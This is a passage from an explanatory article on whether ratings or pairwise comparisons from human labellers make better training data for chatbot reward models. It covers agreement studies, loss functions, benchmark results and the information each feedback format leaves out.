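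The format may still have had an effect. Two groups of three should agree more closely than one person and a group of three, because combining judgments removes some of the noise. Without knowing how often two separate groups would agree if both made choices, we can't tell how much of the 60% comes from the format.

In the reversals, the two answers were also mostly rated closely. The gap between their average ratings was 1.28 points, compared with 1.58 points when both formats favoured the same answer.

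### Ratings and choices from the same people

Contradictions are rarer when the same people answer both questions. In 2011, Yannakakis and Hallam, in *Rating vs. Preference*, described a study of 76 children aged 8 to 10 who played short versions of a game called Bug-Smasher on interactive floor tiles. The children rated the fun of each version from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, then said which of two versions was more fun. They gave equal ratings in 35 of the 105 pairs. For the other 70, the researchers calculated

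(matches − mismatches) / pairs = 0.857

which works out to 65 matches and 5 mismatches, or 7%. (The text of the paper gives a mismatch rate of 16.6%, which doesn't fit this formula.) The children chose right after rating, so they may have remembered their ratings and tried to be consistent.

Each child played the pair in both orders, so Yannakakis and Hallam could look for order effects. Children tended to rate the second game higher whichever version it was, a statistically significant effect. A similar tendency in their choices was much weaker and could have been chance.

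The results of the paper's second study are less clear. Thirty-six adults played a maze game with different camera settings and reported seven feelings, such as fun, boredom and anxiety. Order had a significant effect on the ratings of four feelings and on none of the choices. But across all seven feelings together, the effect was small and not significant in either format. *Ratings are overrated!*, an essay that urges researchers to replace ratings with rankings, cites the paper for significant order effects in the ratings of both data sets, but the first data set supports that claim better than the second.

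Some of the strongest figures in favor of comparisons come from research on emotional intensity. *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions* (Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso, 2021) reviews experiments in which people either rated intensity with a number or said which of two cases was more intense and by how much. The experimenters then built a numerical scale from the comparisons, and its reliability (Cronbach's alpha, which is at most 1, for perfectly consistent measurements) was between 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for the direct ratings.

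The scale from the comparisons also passed tests of whether its intervals were meaningful. Yannakakis and colleagues infer that people experience intensity in degrees and only have trouble turning it into numbers. They caution that other aspects of emotion may not work the same way. The advantage of comparing could well be smaller for chatbot answers, because an answer's quality combines many things, while intensity is closer to a single one.

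### The same comparison three days later

One person can judge the same comparison differently at different times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)* studies whether people like a chatbot to use stored information about them. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared an answer that used their personal details with one that didn't. They could say that either answer was slightly or much better, or that the two were about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier judgments.

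| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so differences between labellers can't explain the changes. The pattern in the table fits Thurstone's model, which predicts more reversals when two items are close. However, the sample is so small that the overall rate could easily be ten points too high or too low, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could be chance. The participants gave no ratings, so the study shows that comparisons are noisy but not whether ratings are noisier.

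The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases where the answers are hardest to tell apart.

The painting experts were more consistent. Each judged 30 pairs twice and gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time. But a pair could come up again after only ten others, so some experts may have remembered their first answers.

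### Two translations on one screen

A comparison changes two things at once: people see two items together, and they choose between them instead of scoring each one. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, separated these changes. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three formats:

- **One at a time:** they marked every error in a translation, with its type and severity, and a formula turned the errors into a score.
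- **Side by side with errors marked:** they did the same work with two translations of the same text on the screen.
- **Side by side with a choice:** they said which translation was better or much better, or that the two were about the same, and marked no errors.

The researchers then used Krippendorff's α to measure how well the translators agreed on which translation was better. As with κ, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

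| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Side by side, errors marked | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Side by side, choice only | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Choosing between translations barely improved agreement. Agreement rose most when translators saw both translations and still analysed each one in detail. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, while a translator who only chooses has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. They acknowledge that neither side-by-side format produced a statistically significant increase in agreement among these experts, though such formats might do so among crowd workers.

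Seeing two translations side by side most clearly helped translators mark shared errors consistently. When two translations from Chinese contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For English to German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%. Consistency also improved between translations that had not appeared together, perhaps because working side by side gave translators a clearer idea of what counted as an error.

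The comparison is imperfect because the translators did the one-at-a-time work in 2023 and the rest in 2024. The researchers also picked translation systems of similar quality, which makes agreement harder in every format. But the results fit those of Zouhar and colleagues, whose judges disagreed less when they scored several translations side by side. Developers may therefore get some of the benefit of comparisons by showing responses together and still collecting scores. Song and colleagues estimate that simply choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

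### Joint and separate evaluation

Seeing two items together can also change what people value. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed this in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), which distinguishes joint evaluation, where people see the options side by side, from separate evaluation, where they see only one. Participants imagined buying a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 and a torn cover.

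| Average price people would pay | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Saw both | $19 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number had little influence on those who saw only one dictionary. A torn cover looks bad even without a comparison. When people saw both dictionaries, the difference in entries became easy to judge and mattered more. Everyone gave prices instead of choosing between the dictionaries, so the reversal came from seeing them together.

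The same thing could happen with chatbot answers. An answer that lists four side effects of a drug may look complete until a labeller sees one that lists seven. In this case, joint evaluation reveals an important difference. But a labeller who sees two answers may also choose based on a small difference in tone or layout that no user would notice, since users usually read only one answer.

One reversal found by Bansal and colleagues shows that ratings and comparisons can favour different qualities. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". The first answer was short and had no blank, while the second was a story that was far too long and gave away the answer. People who rated the answers separately checked them against the instructions and gave the first 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. Of the three people who compared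 the answers, two preferred the second. One of them said it "manages to make a riddle out of it" and found the first boring in comparison.

In a test like Hsee's, Bansal and colleagues showed people both answers, asked them to rate each one, and compared these ratings with those given to answers shown alone. The two sets of ratings implied different results for 58% of the 500 pairs. This suggests that seeing the answers together matters even when the scale stays the same. But the 58% figure has the same weakness as the 60% figure, because nobody measured how often two sets of separate ratings would disagree.

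The benefit of comparing may also depend on the type of judgment. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment (2015)* proposes that judgments based on feeling are by nature more comparative than reasoned ones. The painting results are compatible with this, since comparisons improved agreement most for overall quality and artistic conception, and least for coloration. If the hypothesis is right, the choice between comparisons and ratings should matter more for poems than for answers to arithmetic problems.

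### Why agreement is not the same as validity

If the formats measure different things, the one with higher agreement may not be the better guide to quality. Labellers who always picked the longer answer would agree perfectly, but they would train a reward model only to favour length. Disagreement can also be informative, for instance when one labeller checks a fact that the others assume is correct.

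Some evidence suggests that comparisons improve validity as well as agreement. Zhao and colleagues had experts discuss the paintings and sort them into high, medium and low quality. For sets of three paintings, one from each group, the rankings from comparisons matched the experts' order 92% of the time, and the rankings from ratings matched it 86% of the time. The experts probably compared paintings as they sorted them, though, so this standard isn't fully independent of the formats.

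The translation study offers a more direct check, because people can verify an error. Song and colleagues examined 50 Chinese passages translated by one system and found many real accuracy errors that translators had marked when they saw translations side by side but missed when they saw the translation alone. But this gain came from a format in which translators marked errors, and a plain choice between two translations wouldn't have recorded those errors.

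### The evaluation format can change which model looks better

The difference between formats also affects how developers test a trained model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings with a pointwise loss and another on comparisons with a pairwise loss. They had too few human judgments to train these models, so they used about 25,000 ratings and 46,500 comparisons from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Alpaca-7B then generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People either compared each selected answer with one from an older OpenAI model or rated the two separately.

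| How people evaluated the answers | Gain in win rate over Alpaca-7B, reward model trained on ratings | Gain in win rate over Alpaca-7B, reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

When people compared answers, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by about twice as much as the one trained on ratings, a lead of almost six points. When people rated answers instead, that lead disappeared and the model trained on comparisons did 0.7 points worse. The disappearance of the lead is more important than the 0.7-point gap, which is too small on 553 prompts to show that training on ratings was better.

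With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a smaller network as the reward model, the ranking of the two reward models reversed between rating and comparison evaluations. The reward model trained on ratings won 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings but lost 43.9% to 47.3% under comparisons. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the pairwise loss. The model trained on converted ratings still led 46% to 42% under ratings and trailed 45% to 47.3% under comparisons, so the difference in training losses can't fully explain the reversal.

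GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training judgments, so each reward model may have learned GPT-3.5-Turbo's tendencies in one format and then scored well when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the test in that same format. The pattern is weaker with human judges, which may be because they did not supply the training data. A developer who trains on comparisons and tests only with comparisons could still overestimate how much improvement users will notice when they read one answer at a time.

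## Do comparisons train better reward models than ratings?

Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on both formats, but a language model supplied the training judgments. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had human labellers rate and compare the same answers to the same prompts. The best reward model from each format did about equally well on a standard benchmark. A model trained on the ratings and then the comparisons did slightly better than either.

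### Rating and comparing the same answers

Labellers saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which answer was slightly better, better or much better, or that neither was valid, and explained their choice. Wang and colleagues didn't allow ties because they wanted labellers to look closely at small differences.

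The labellers therefore saw both answers while rating, and compared them right after rating them. The test doesn't cover the case where calibration is hardest, which is when people rate single answers hours apart.

Three to five labellers judged each pair. The researchers coded the choices from −3 to 3, kept the three that were closest together, and rounded their average to get one label. They dropped every pair whose three closest choices spanned more than 2 points, which removed 10% of the data. For example, if four labellers gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair would be dropped. The researchers also dropped pairs whose average rounded to 0, such as −1, −1 and 1. That left 7,118 pairs.

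They measured agreement with a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

| Judgments | κ |
|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.489 |
| Closest three, without pairs spanning more than 2 points | 0.843 |
| Also without pairs averaging 0 | 0.878 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 0.791 |

The filtering greatly increased agreement among the comparisons, but its last step raises κ almost automatically because it removes the pairs that labellers found hardest to tell apart. So 0.843 is probably the fairer figure to compare with the ratings.

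Filtering can also favour ratings. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 students rate 800 translations from 1 to 5, while 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Agreement was nearly identical at first, with Krippendorff's α at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. The researchers then standardised the ratings and kept only the students who were most consistent with themselves. Agreement rose to 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, but only eight raters and five comparers remained. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites these filtered figures as evidence that ratings are more reliable, but 13 people are a small sample for that conclusion.

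In the HelpSteer2 data, comparisons and ratings mostly agreed. Preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, labellers consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can separate answers that share a rating.

Some of those preferences could be due to chance, because labellers had to choose one response as better. Three people who guess between the two "slightly better" options all agree a quarter of the time. If five people guess, at least three always agree, so keeping the three closest labels would always produce a preference. A better test is whether the extra distinctions help to train a reward model.

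### Losses that use the strength of a preference

The standard pairwise loss ignores whether an answer was slightly or much better. Wang and colleagues tried two losses that use this information. Write d for r(preferred) − r(rejected), and let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

- margin loss = −log σ(d − m)
- scaled loss = −m · log σ(d)

The margin loss, which Meta's researchers introduced for the language model Llama 2, changes how large a gap the reward model has to put between the scores of the two responses. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data.

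| Reward gap d | Labeller's judgment | Standard loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the first row, the reward model already ranks the answers correctly, with a wide gap, but the margin loss is still substantial and pushes the scores further apart. The scaled loss is small there and largest in the last row, where the reward model reverses a clear preference. Wang and colleagues also expect the scaled loss to be less sensitive to labelling errors, since people make more of these when the difference between the answers is slight.

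The scaled loss changes what a reward gap means. Suppose three labellers judge A slightly better than B, one judges B much better, and each judgment is a separate record. The standard loss is minimised at a gap of ln 3 in favour of A. The scaled loss gives the one strong judgment as much weight as the three slight ones combined, so it is minimised at a gap of 0.

Both losses also depend on labellers meaning the same thing by "much better", and they may not. For the successor data set, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired labellers through two companies. One company's judgments clustered around "better" in either direction, while the other's clustered around no difference. The companies may have trained labellers differently, or the second company's prompts may have produced answers of more similar quality. If training was the cause, the scaled loss gives one company's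 labellers more influence for no good reason.

The values 1, 2 and 3 are a guess. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a later reward model called INF-ORM used weights of 1, 3 and 10 and took the strength of each preference from the language model GPT-4o. *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that such losses are not based on a model of how people choose between "slightly" and "much" better. It proposes learning the boundaries between these labels from the data.

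Suppose the boundaries between the four labels lie at reward gaps of −2, 0 and 2. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the chance that a labeller calls A much better is σ(1 − 2) = 27%. The chance of "A slightly better" is σ(1 − 0) − σ(1 − 2) = 46%, which leaves 22% for "B slightly better" and 5% for "B much better". Training adjusts the scores and the boundaries together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Reward models trained this way matched or beat those trained with margin and scaled losses on several benchmarks, and about 85% of their predictions of preference strength were within one level of the labeller's choice.

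### Benchmark scores for each format

Wang and colleagues started every reward model from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better answer higher.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities, squared error | 92.4 |
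| Helpfulness ratings only, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, standard loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with standard loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with margin loss | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

The final step was to extend the change in the network's weights between the ratings stage and the comparison stage by about half. This raised the best score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models at the time.

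With the usual pipelines, models trained on ratings with squared error scored 1.5 points higher than models trained on comparisons with the standard loss. Most of that lead disappears when the pairwise loss uses the strength of each preference, and the remaining 0.3 points amount to roughly ten prompts. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench, and reported the best score, so small differences could be luck. They conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the labels.

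RewardBench asks which of two answers is better, so if it favours either format, it should favour comparisons. The ratings model did well anyway.

The filtering mattered about as much as the loss function. When the researchers put back the pairs on which labellers disagreed widely, the best model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used every judgment instead of just the closest three, it fell to 92.3.

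Kreutzer and colleagues found a clearer advantage for ratings in their translation study. A reward model trained on standardised ratings with squared error ranked translations more accurately than a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons. They measured accuracy against the number of edits each translation needed to match a reference. However, the two models differed in loss as well as feedback format, and different students gave the ratings and the comparisons.

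### Keeping the loss fixed and changing the labels

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the labels or the loss. They trained the helpfulness model further with the scaled loss, using pairs converted from the original ratings, and its score fell slightly, from 93.0 to 92.9. Real comparisons raised it to 93.7 under the same loss. So the gain came from something the labellers expressed in their comparisons but not in their ratings. This is better evidence than the 45.5% figure that comparisons capture finer distinctions.

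It isn't evidence that comparisons are better on their own, because the model had already learned from the same ratings and the converted pairs had little left to teach it. Direct preference optimisation gives a more even contest, because the policy doesn't start from a model trained on the ratings. The researchers trained one policy on the comparisons and another on converted ratings:

| Test, with a language model as judge | Before training | Converted ratings | Comparisons |
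|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (judge compares answers) | 38.1 | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| Arena Hard (judge compares answers) | 55.7 | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| MT Bench (judge rates answers from 1 to 10) | 8.22 | 8.61 | 8.66 |

Comparisons did clearly better on the first two tests and hardly better on the third. The judge gives ratings only in the third test, so the results resemble Bansal and colleagues' finding that each format looked best when the evaluation also used it. The tests also use different prompts, which could explain some of the difference.

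The order of training also mattered. A model trained on comparisons and then ratings scored 92.2, lower than a model trained on ratings alone. The comparison model's scores ranged from about −35 to 5, while the helpfulness ratings ranged from 0 to 4, so training on ratings began with very large errors.

### What later reward models have done

These scores are now outdated. By 2025 the best reward models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, and HelpSteer3-Preference called the benchmark "no longer relevant". In some of its mathematics prompts, for example, the better and worse answers are formatted differently, so a reward model can pick the right one without checking the mathematics.

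On RM-Bench, a newer test in which the worse answer may differ from the better one by a single wrong word, the 2024 winner scored 70.7%. On the hardest part, where the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, it scored 48.0%, slightly worse than guessing. For its new data set, the team collected more than 40,000 graded comparisons and no new ratings. It trained new Bradley-Terry models with the scaled loss, and the best of them scored 82.4% overall and 80.0% on the hardest part.

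Other developers have done well without strength information. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained on 26 million pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Language models guided by human judgments selected and labelled most of the pairs. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model led seven benchmarks, at about a ninth of the size of the 2024 winner. Liu and colleagues also compared several older reward models built on one base model, some with modified losses, and found that the one with the standard loss had the best average score. They caution that this may not hold for other base models.

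Liu and colleagues used comparisons because they couldn't calibrate their human and machine labellers to a shared standard for scores. They say, however, that asking language models to score answers one at a time has worked better in other research.

Many newer reward models write a critique before they judge. The HelpSteer3-Preference team trained one that reached 85.5% on RM-Bench by averaging 32 attempts, but even a single attempt takes over a hundred times as much computing as a Bradley-Terry score. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 86.2 on three benchmarks for its own such model and 85.6 for the 2025 Skywork model, so the older method is still close. Some of these newer models combine ratings with comparisons. The one in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives each answer a helpfulness score and also picks a winner. Training rewards it for the right pick and penalizes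 scores that are inaccurate or contradict its pick.

A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better policy. The HelpSteer3-Preference team used three reward models to train the same language model, which scored 62.4 on Arena Hard beforehand:

| Reward model | RM-Bench score | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| New, multilingual data | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| New, English data | 79.9 | 87.0 |
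| 2024 winner | 70.7 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the best benchmark score produced the weakest policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise concludes that good benchmark accuracy is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient. A one-point difference on RewardBench between ratings and comparisons is therefore weak evidence about which would train a better chatbot.

### When numerical scores are already available

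Sometimes a developer already has numerical scores, for example from a program that checks answers, and only has to choose the loss. Lee and colleagues compared two losses for this case, squared error on the scores themselves and squared error on the differences between scores for the same prompt.

Suppose two answers to one prompt have scores of 9 and 8, and two answers to another have scores of 3 and 2. The first prompt may be easier, or a more lenient labeller may have scored both of its answers. Subtracting the scores within each prompt gives a difference of 1 in both cases, which removes the six-point shift between the prompts.

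The shift can mislead a pointwise loss. Say the higher-scoring answers to each prompt contain a worked example, and the reward model can detect examples but can't tell which prompt is easier. The data contain these scores:

| | With an example | Without an example |
|---|---|---|
| Easier prompt | 9 | 8, 8 |
| Harder prompt | 3, 3 | 2 |

Answers with an example score 5 on average and answers without one score 6, because more of the answers with examples happen to come from the harder prompt. A reward model trained on these scores with squared error therefore learns that examples make answers worse. But between two answers to the same prompt, the one with an example always scores one point higher than the one without.

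Taking differences adds noise, though. If each score has an independent error with a variance of 1, the difference between two scores has an error with a variance of 2. Taking differences also removes information about features that don't vary among the answers to a prompt. If every answer to one prompt had an example and no answer to another did, comparing answers within each prompt wouldn't show how much an example affects the score. A model trained with a pointwise loss could still learn this from many prompts, provided that the prompts' difficulty didn't distort the scores.

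Lee and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight scored answers to each. The answers were of two kinds, one of them rare for any given prompt. The researchers varied how rare it was and how much the scores shifted from prompt to prompt. They then measured regret, the reward lost by picking the answer that the model scores highest instead of the truly best one. Positive numbers in the table mean that the loss on differences had lower regret:

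| Size of the shift between prompts | Rare kind never appears | Rare kind is 2% of answers | Rare kind is 20% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.004 | −0.0002 |
| 0.5 | −0.815 | +0.019 | +0.009 |
| 2 | −0.569 | +0.249 | +0.125 |

With no shift, the pointwise loss was slightly better, and its advantage was larger when the rare kind was missing. With a large shift, the loss on differences was much better as long as both kinds appeared. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can mix the two losses and choose the proportions by testing on held-out differences. In the simulation, this did about as well as the better loss whenever the rare kind appeared.

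The researchers also used real text, with 1,000 prompts and 1,000 answers to each from a small language model. Three existing reward models scored the answers. The researchers then trained simple linear scorers on 800 of the prompts and tested them on the rest. With 64 or more scored answers per prompt, the loss on differences gave lower regret for all three sources of scores. At 512 answers, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

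Human labellers rarely judge 64 answers to one prompt, so the result matters most when software provides the scores. Two of the three sources were Skywork models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. Differencing removes that constant, but this can't fully explain the result, because the largest reduction came with the third source, ArmoRM, whose developers trained it on ratings.

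In a final experiment, reward models guided a language model's search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. Those trained on pairs led to 16 and 13 correct answers, compared with 15 and 10 for those trained on scores. With only one search run for each, these differences are too small to show which loss is better.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

In the 2017 test with oracle scores, comparisons worked much better than exact totals for simulated robots, possibly because a few very large totals dominated the squared error. Metz and colleagues' simulated ratings range from 1 to 10, so they have no such extremes.

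Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback in ten environments, which included walking robots, a robot arm and simulated driving. A program produced ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of flawed behaviour, and two kinds of feedback that they call descriptive. For the descriptive kinds, the program grouped similar moments of behaviour, then either scored each group or picked the better of two groups.

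Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The two descriptive kinds usually did best, even though one used squared error and the other a pairwise loss. Both apply to single moments, while a rating or comparison covers up to 50 steps and doesn't show which of them mattered. In these experiments, what the feedback was about seems to have mattered more than its format.

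Metz and colleagues also added errors to the feedback. As the errors grew, the rewards learned from ratings and from comparisons both moved further from the true reward, while those learned from descriptions were less affected. But these errors were random, unlike the consistent bias of a lenient or strict labeller.

Combining formats helped less reliably than in HelpSteer2-Preference. Averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single model for Half-Cheetah, but no better than a typical single model for Walker2d, another two-legged robot. Wang and colleagues had trained one network on ratings and then on comparisons. Metz and colleagues instead averaged the outputs of separate networks, so a poor reward model could pull down the result.

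## What information do comparisons leave out?

In the HelpSteer2 experiments, comparisons improved a reward model that had already learned from ratings of the same answers, so they contained information the ratings lacked. But a comparison that records only which answer is better leaves out how good either answer is and how much the difference between them matters.

### How much one judgment can reveal

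A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit of information. A rating from 1 to 7 carries at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. A labeller who reads two answers can therefore supply up to 5.6 bits by rating both, but only 1 bit by choosing between them.

Labelling errors reduce the information in both comparisons and ratings. If labellers pick the better answer 90% of the time, each choice carries at most 0.53 bits about which answer is better. At 75% accuracy, the limit falls to 0.19 bits. If a labeller rates answers on a seven-point scale, gives the correct rating half the time and usually misses by one point otherwise, each rating carries about 1.5 bits, provided the answers are spread evenly over the scale. A labeller who gives every answer a 6 or a 7 supplies at most 1 bit per rating.

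Converting ratings into choices can only lose information, so comparisons have an advantage only if people judge better when they compare. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that, in experiments on a variety of tasks, single ratings were often much noisier than single comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, for the same number of judgments, comparisons give a smaller worst-case error if their noise is low enough relative to the noise in ratings. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of items or judgments.

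### When both answers are bad

Suppose someone asks a model how much of a painkiller is safe for a child, and both of its answers give a dangerous dose. The labeller picks the one that is written more clearly. This choice is recorded in the same way as a choice between two excellent answers, whereas ratings of 1 and 2 out of 7 would have shown that both answers to this question were bad.

Comparisons leave an additive constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. This does little harm when training only has to favour one answer over another, because the constant doesn't affect the best policy. It matters when a developer has to decide whether an answer is good enough to show to a user, or whether a prompt needs better answers before anyone compares them.

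Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. In a simple version with only thumbs up and thumbs down,

P(thumbs up) = σ(score − threshold)

and training learns the threshold along with the scores. If two answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, people prefer the first 69% of the time wherever the threshold lies. With a threshold of 0, the answers get a thumbs up 77% and 60% of the time. With a threshold of 2, the figures fall to 31% and 17%.

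In simulations, Fageot and colleagues found a case where mixing ratings and comparisons beat using either alone on the same budget. In that case, the order of the best items mattered most, and the program concentrated the comparisons on those items. Developers can also get some absolute information by adding an option to the comparison form. HelpSteer2, for example, let labellers mark both answers as invalid.

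### One medical error against two improvements in style

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons don't record how much an improvement on one prompt matters relative to an improvement on another, which training needs. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on two others. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but if correcting the error is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, model A is better by 100 to 0.4.

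They prove that no algorithm that learns only from choices between answers to the same prompt can always select the best available model. The proof needs just two models and two prompts. Suppose A gives the better answer to a medical prompt and B gives the better answer to a writing prompt, and consider two developers with different priorities:

| | Value of A's better medical answer | Value of B's better writing answer | Better model |
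|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a health service | 100 | 0.2 | A |
| Developer of a tool for novelists | 0.1 | 0.2 | B |

Both developers prefer A's answer to the medical prompt and B's answer to the writing prompt. Their labellers would therefore record the same choices, however many comparisons they made. An algorithm given the same data has to select the same model for both developers, so its choice is wrong for one of them. This happens even if each developer's labellers all agree with one another.

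In the proof, the algorithm can select only A or B. If training could combine A's medical answer with B's writing answer, pairwise choices would be enough, because that combination would be best for both developers. The theorem therefore matters only when improving the answer to one prompt makes the answer to another worse.

Such trade-offs are likely in practice, since one network answers every prompt and the training penalty limits how far it can move from its starting point. Whitfill and Slocum looked for them by tracking 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons was higher at the end of training than at the start. Some of these increases may be harmless. For example, if a labeller picked the wrong answer, a better model will fit that choice less well.

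### Can choice frequencies show what matters?

The theorem also assumes that each choice reveals only which answer is better. A defender of the Bradley-Terry model can reply that real choices are noisy, and that how often people prefer one answer shows how much better it is.

How often people choose one response over another shows how easily they can tell which is better, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum give two examples. In one, two responses are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. People would choose correctly almost every time in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model would assign similar reward gaps.

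Labellers usually compare each pair only once, but a reward model can still learn from similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025), which measures how well reward models learn the strength of preferences separately from their order, notes that a Bradley-Terry model can learn a significant amount about strength from choices alone.

Their third objection is that the distribution of preference strengths people report has a sharper peak and thinner tails than the logistic distribution. That isn't a good test of the model, because Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the random error in a comparison, not for the strengths of preferences across thousands of different pairs.

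### Asking people what an improvement is worth

To measure strength of preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to pick the better of two responses and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments. The researchers reported that stating an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per item.

One labeller was willing to pay 6.34 (in standardised units) for a proper answer to a question about data structures instead of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The amount was 0.13 for a more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family".

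The training loss for each pair is

(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − w)²

where w is the stated amount. Whitfill and Slocum adapted direct preference optimisation to use this loss and compared it with the standard version, which uses only the choices.

Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers judged the responses to each prompt and also said which model they preferred as a whole. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, of which the amounts got 44 right and the choices 16. (Some cases count as right for both because the labeller liked the models equally.)

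Choices were usually enough, but the amounts were a much better guide when the methods disagreed. This advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers piloted several versions of the test and expanded one that had given promising results.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full data set:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
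| Ranked the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same measure, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same measure, pairs differing mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts did better on important differences and worse on style, which fits the paper's argument. But both models ranked responses barely better than guessing and lost the great majority of their Arena-Hard comparisons, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the method would do for a strong chatbot.

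The amounts are also uncertain. Nobody paid any money, and on a small shared set the labellers agreed only about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put the labellers on a common scale. As with the standardised translation scores, this can mislead if one labeller happened to see more important differences than another.

The labellers saw both responses and judged the difference between them. Because they were making graded comparisons, these results don't show that developers should go back to rating single responses. Whitfill and Slocum themselves reject ordinary rating scales for this purpose, because a 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a 1.

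A short scale also limits how large a difference raters can record. Suppose the medical correction raises a rating from 1 to 7, and each improvement in style raises one from 5 to 6. Seven improvements in style would then outweigh the correction. If each style improvement is actually worth 0.2 and the correction is worth 100, it should take more than 500.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

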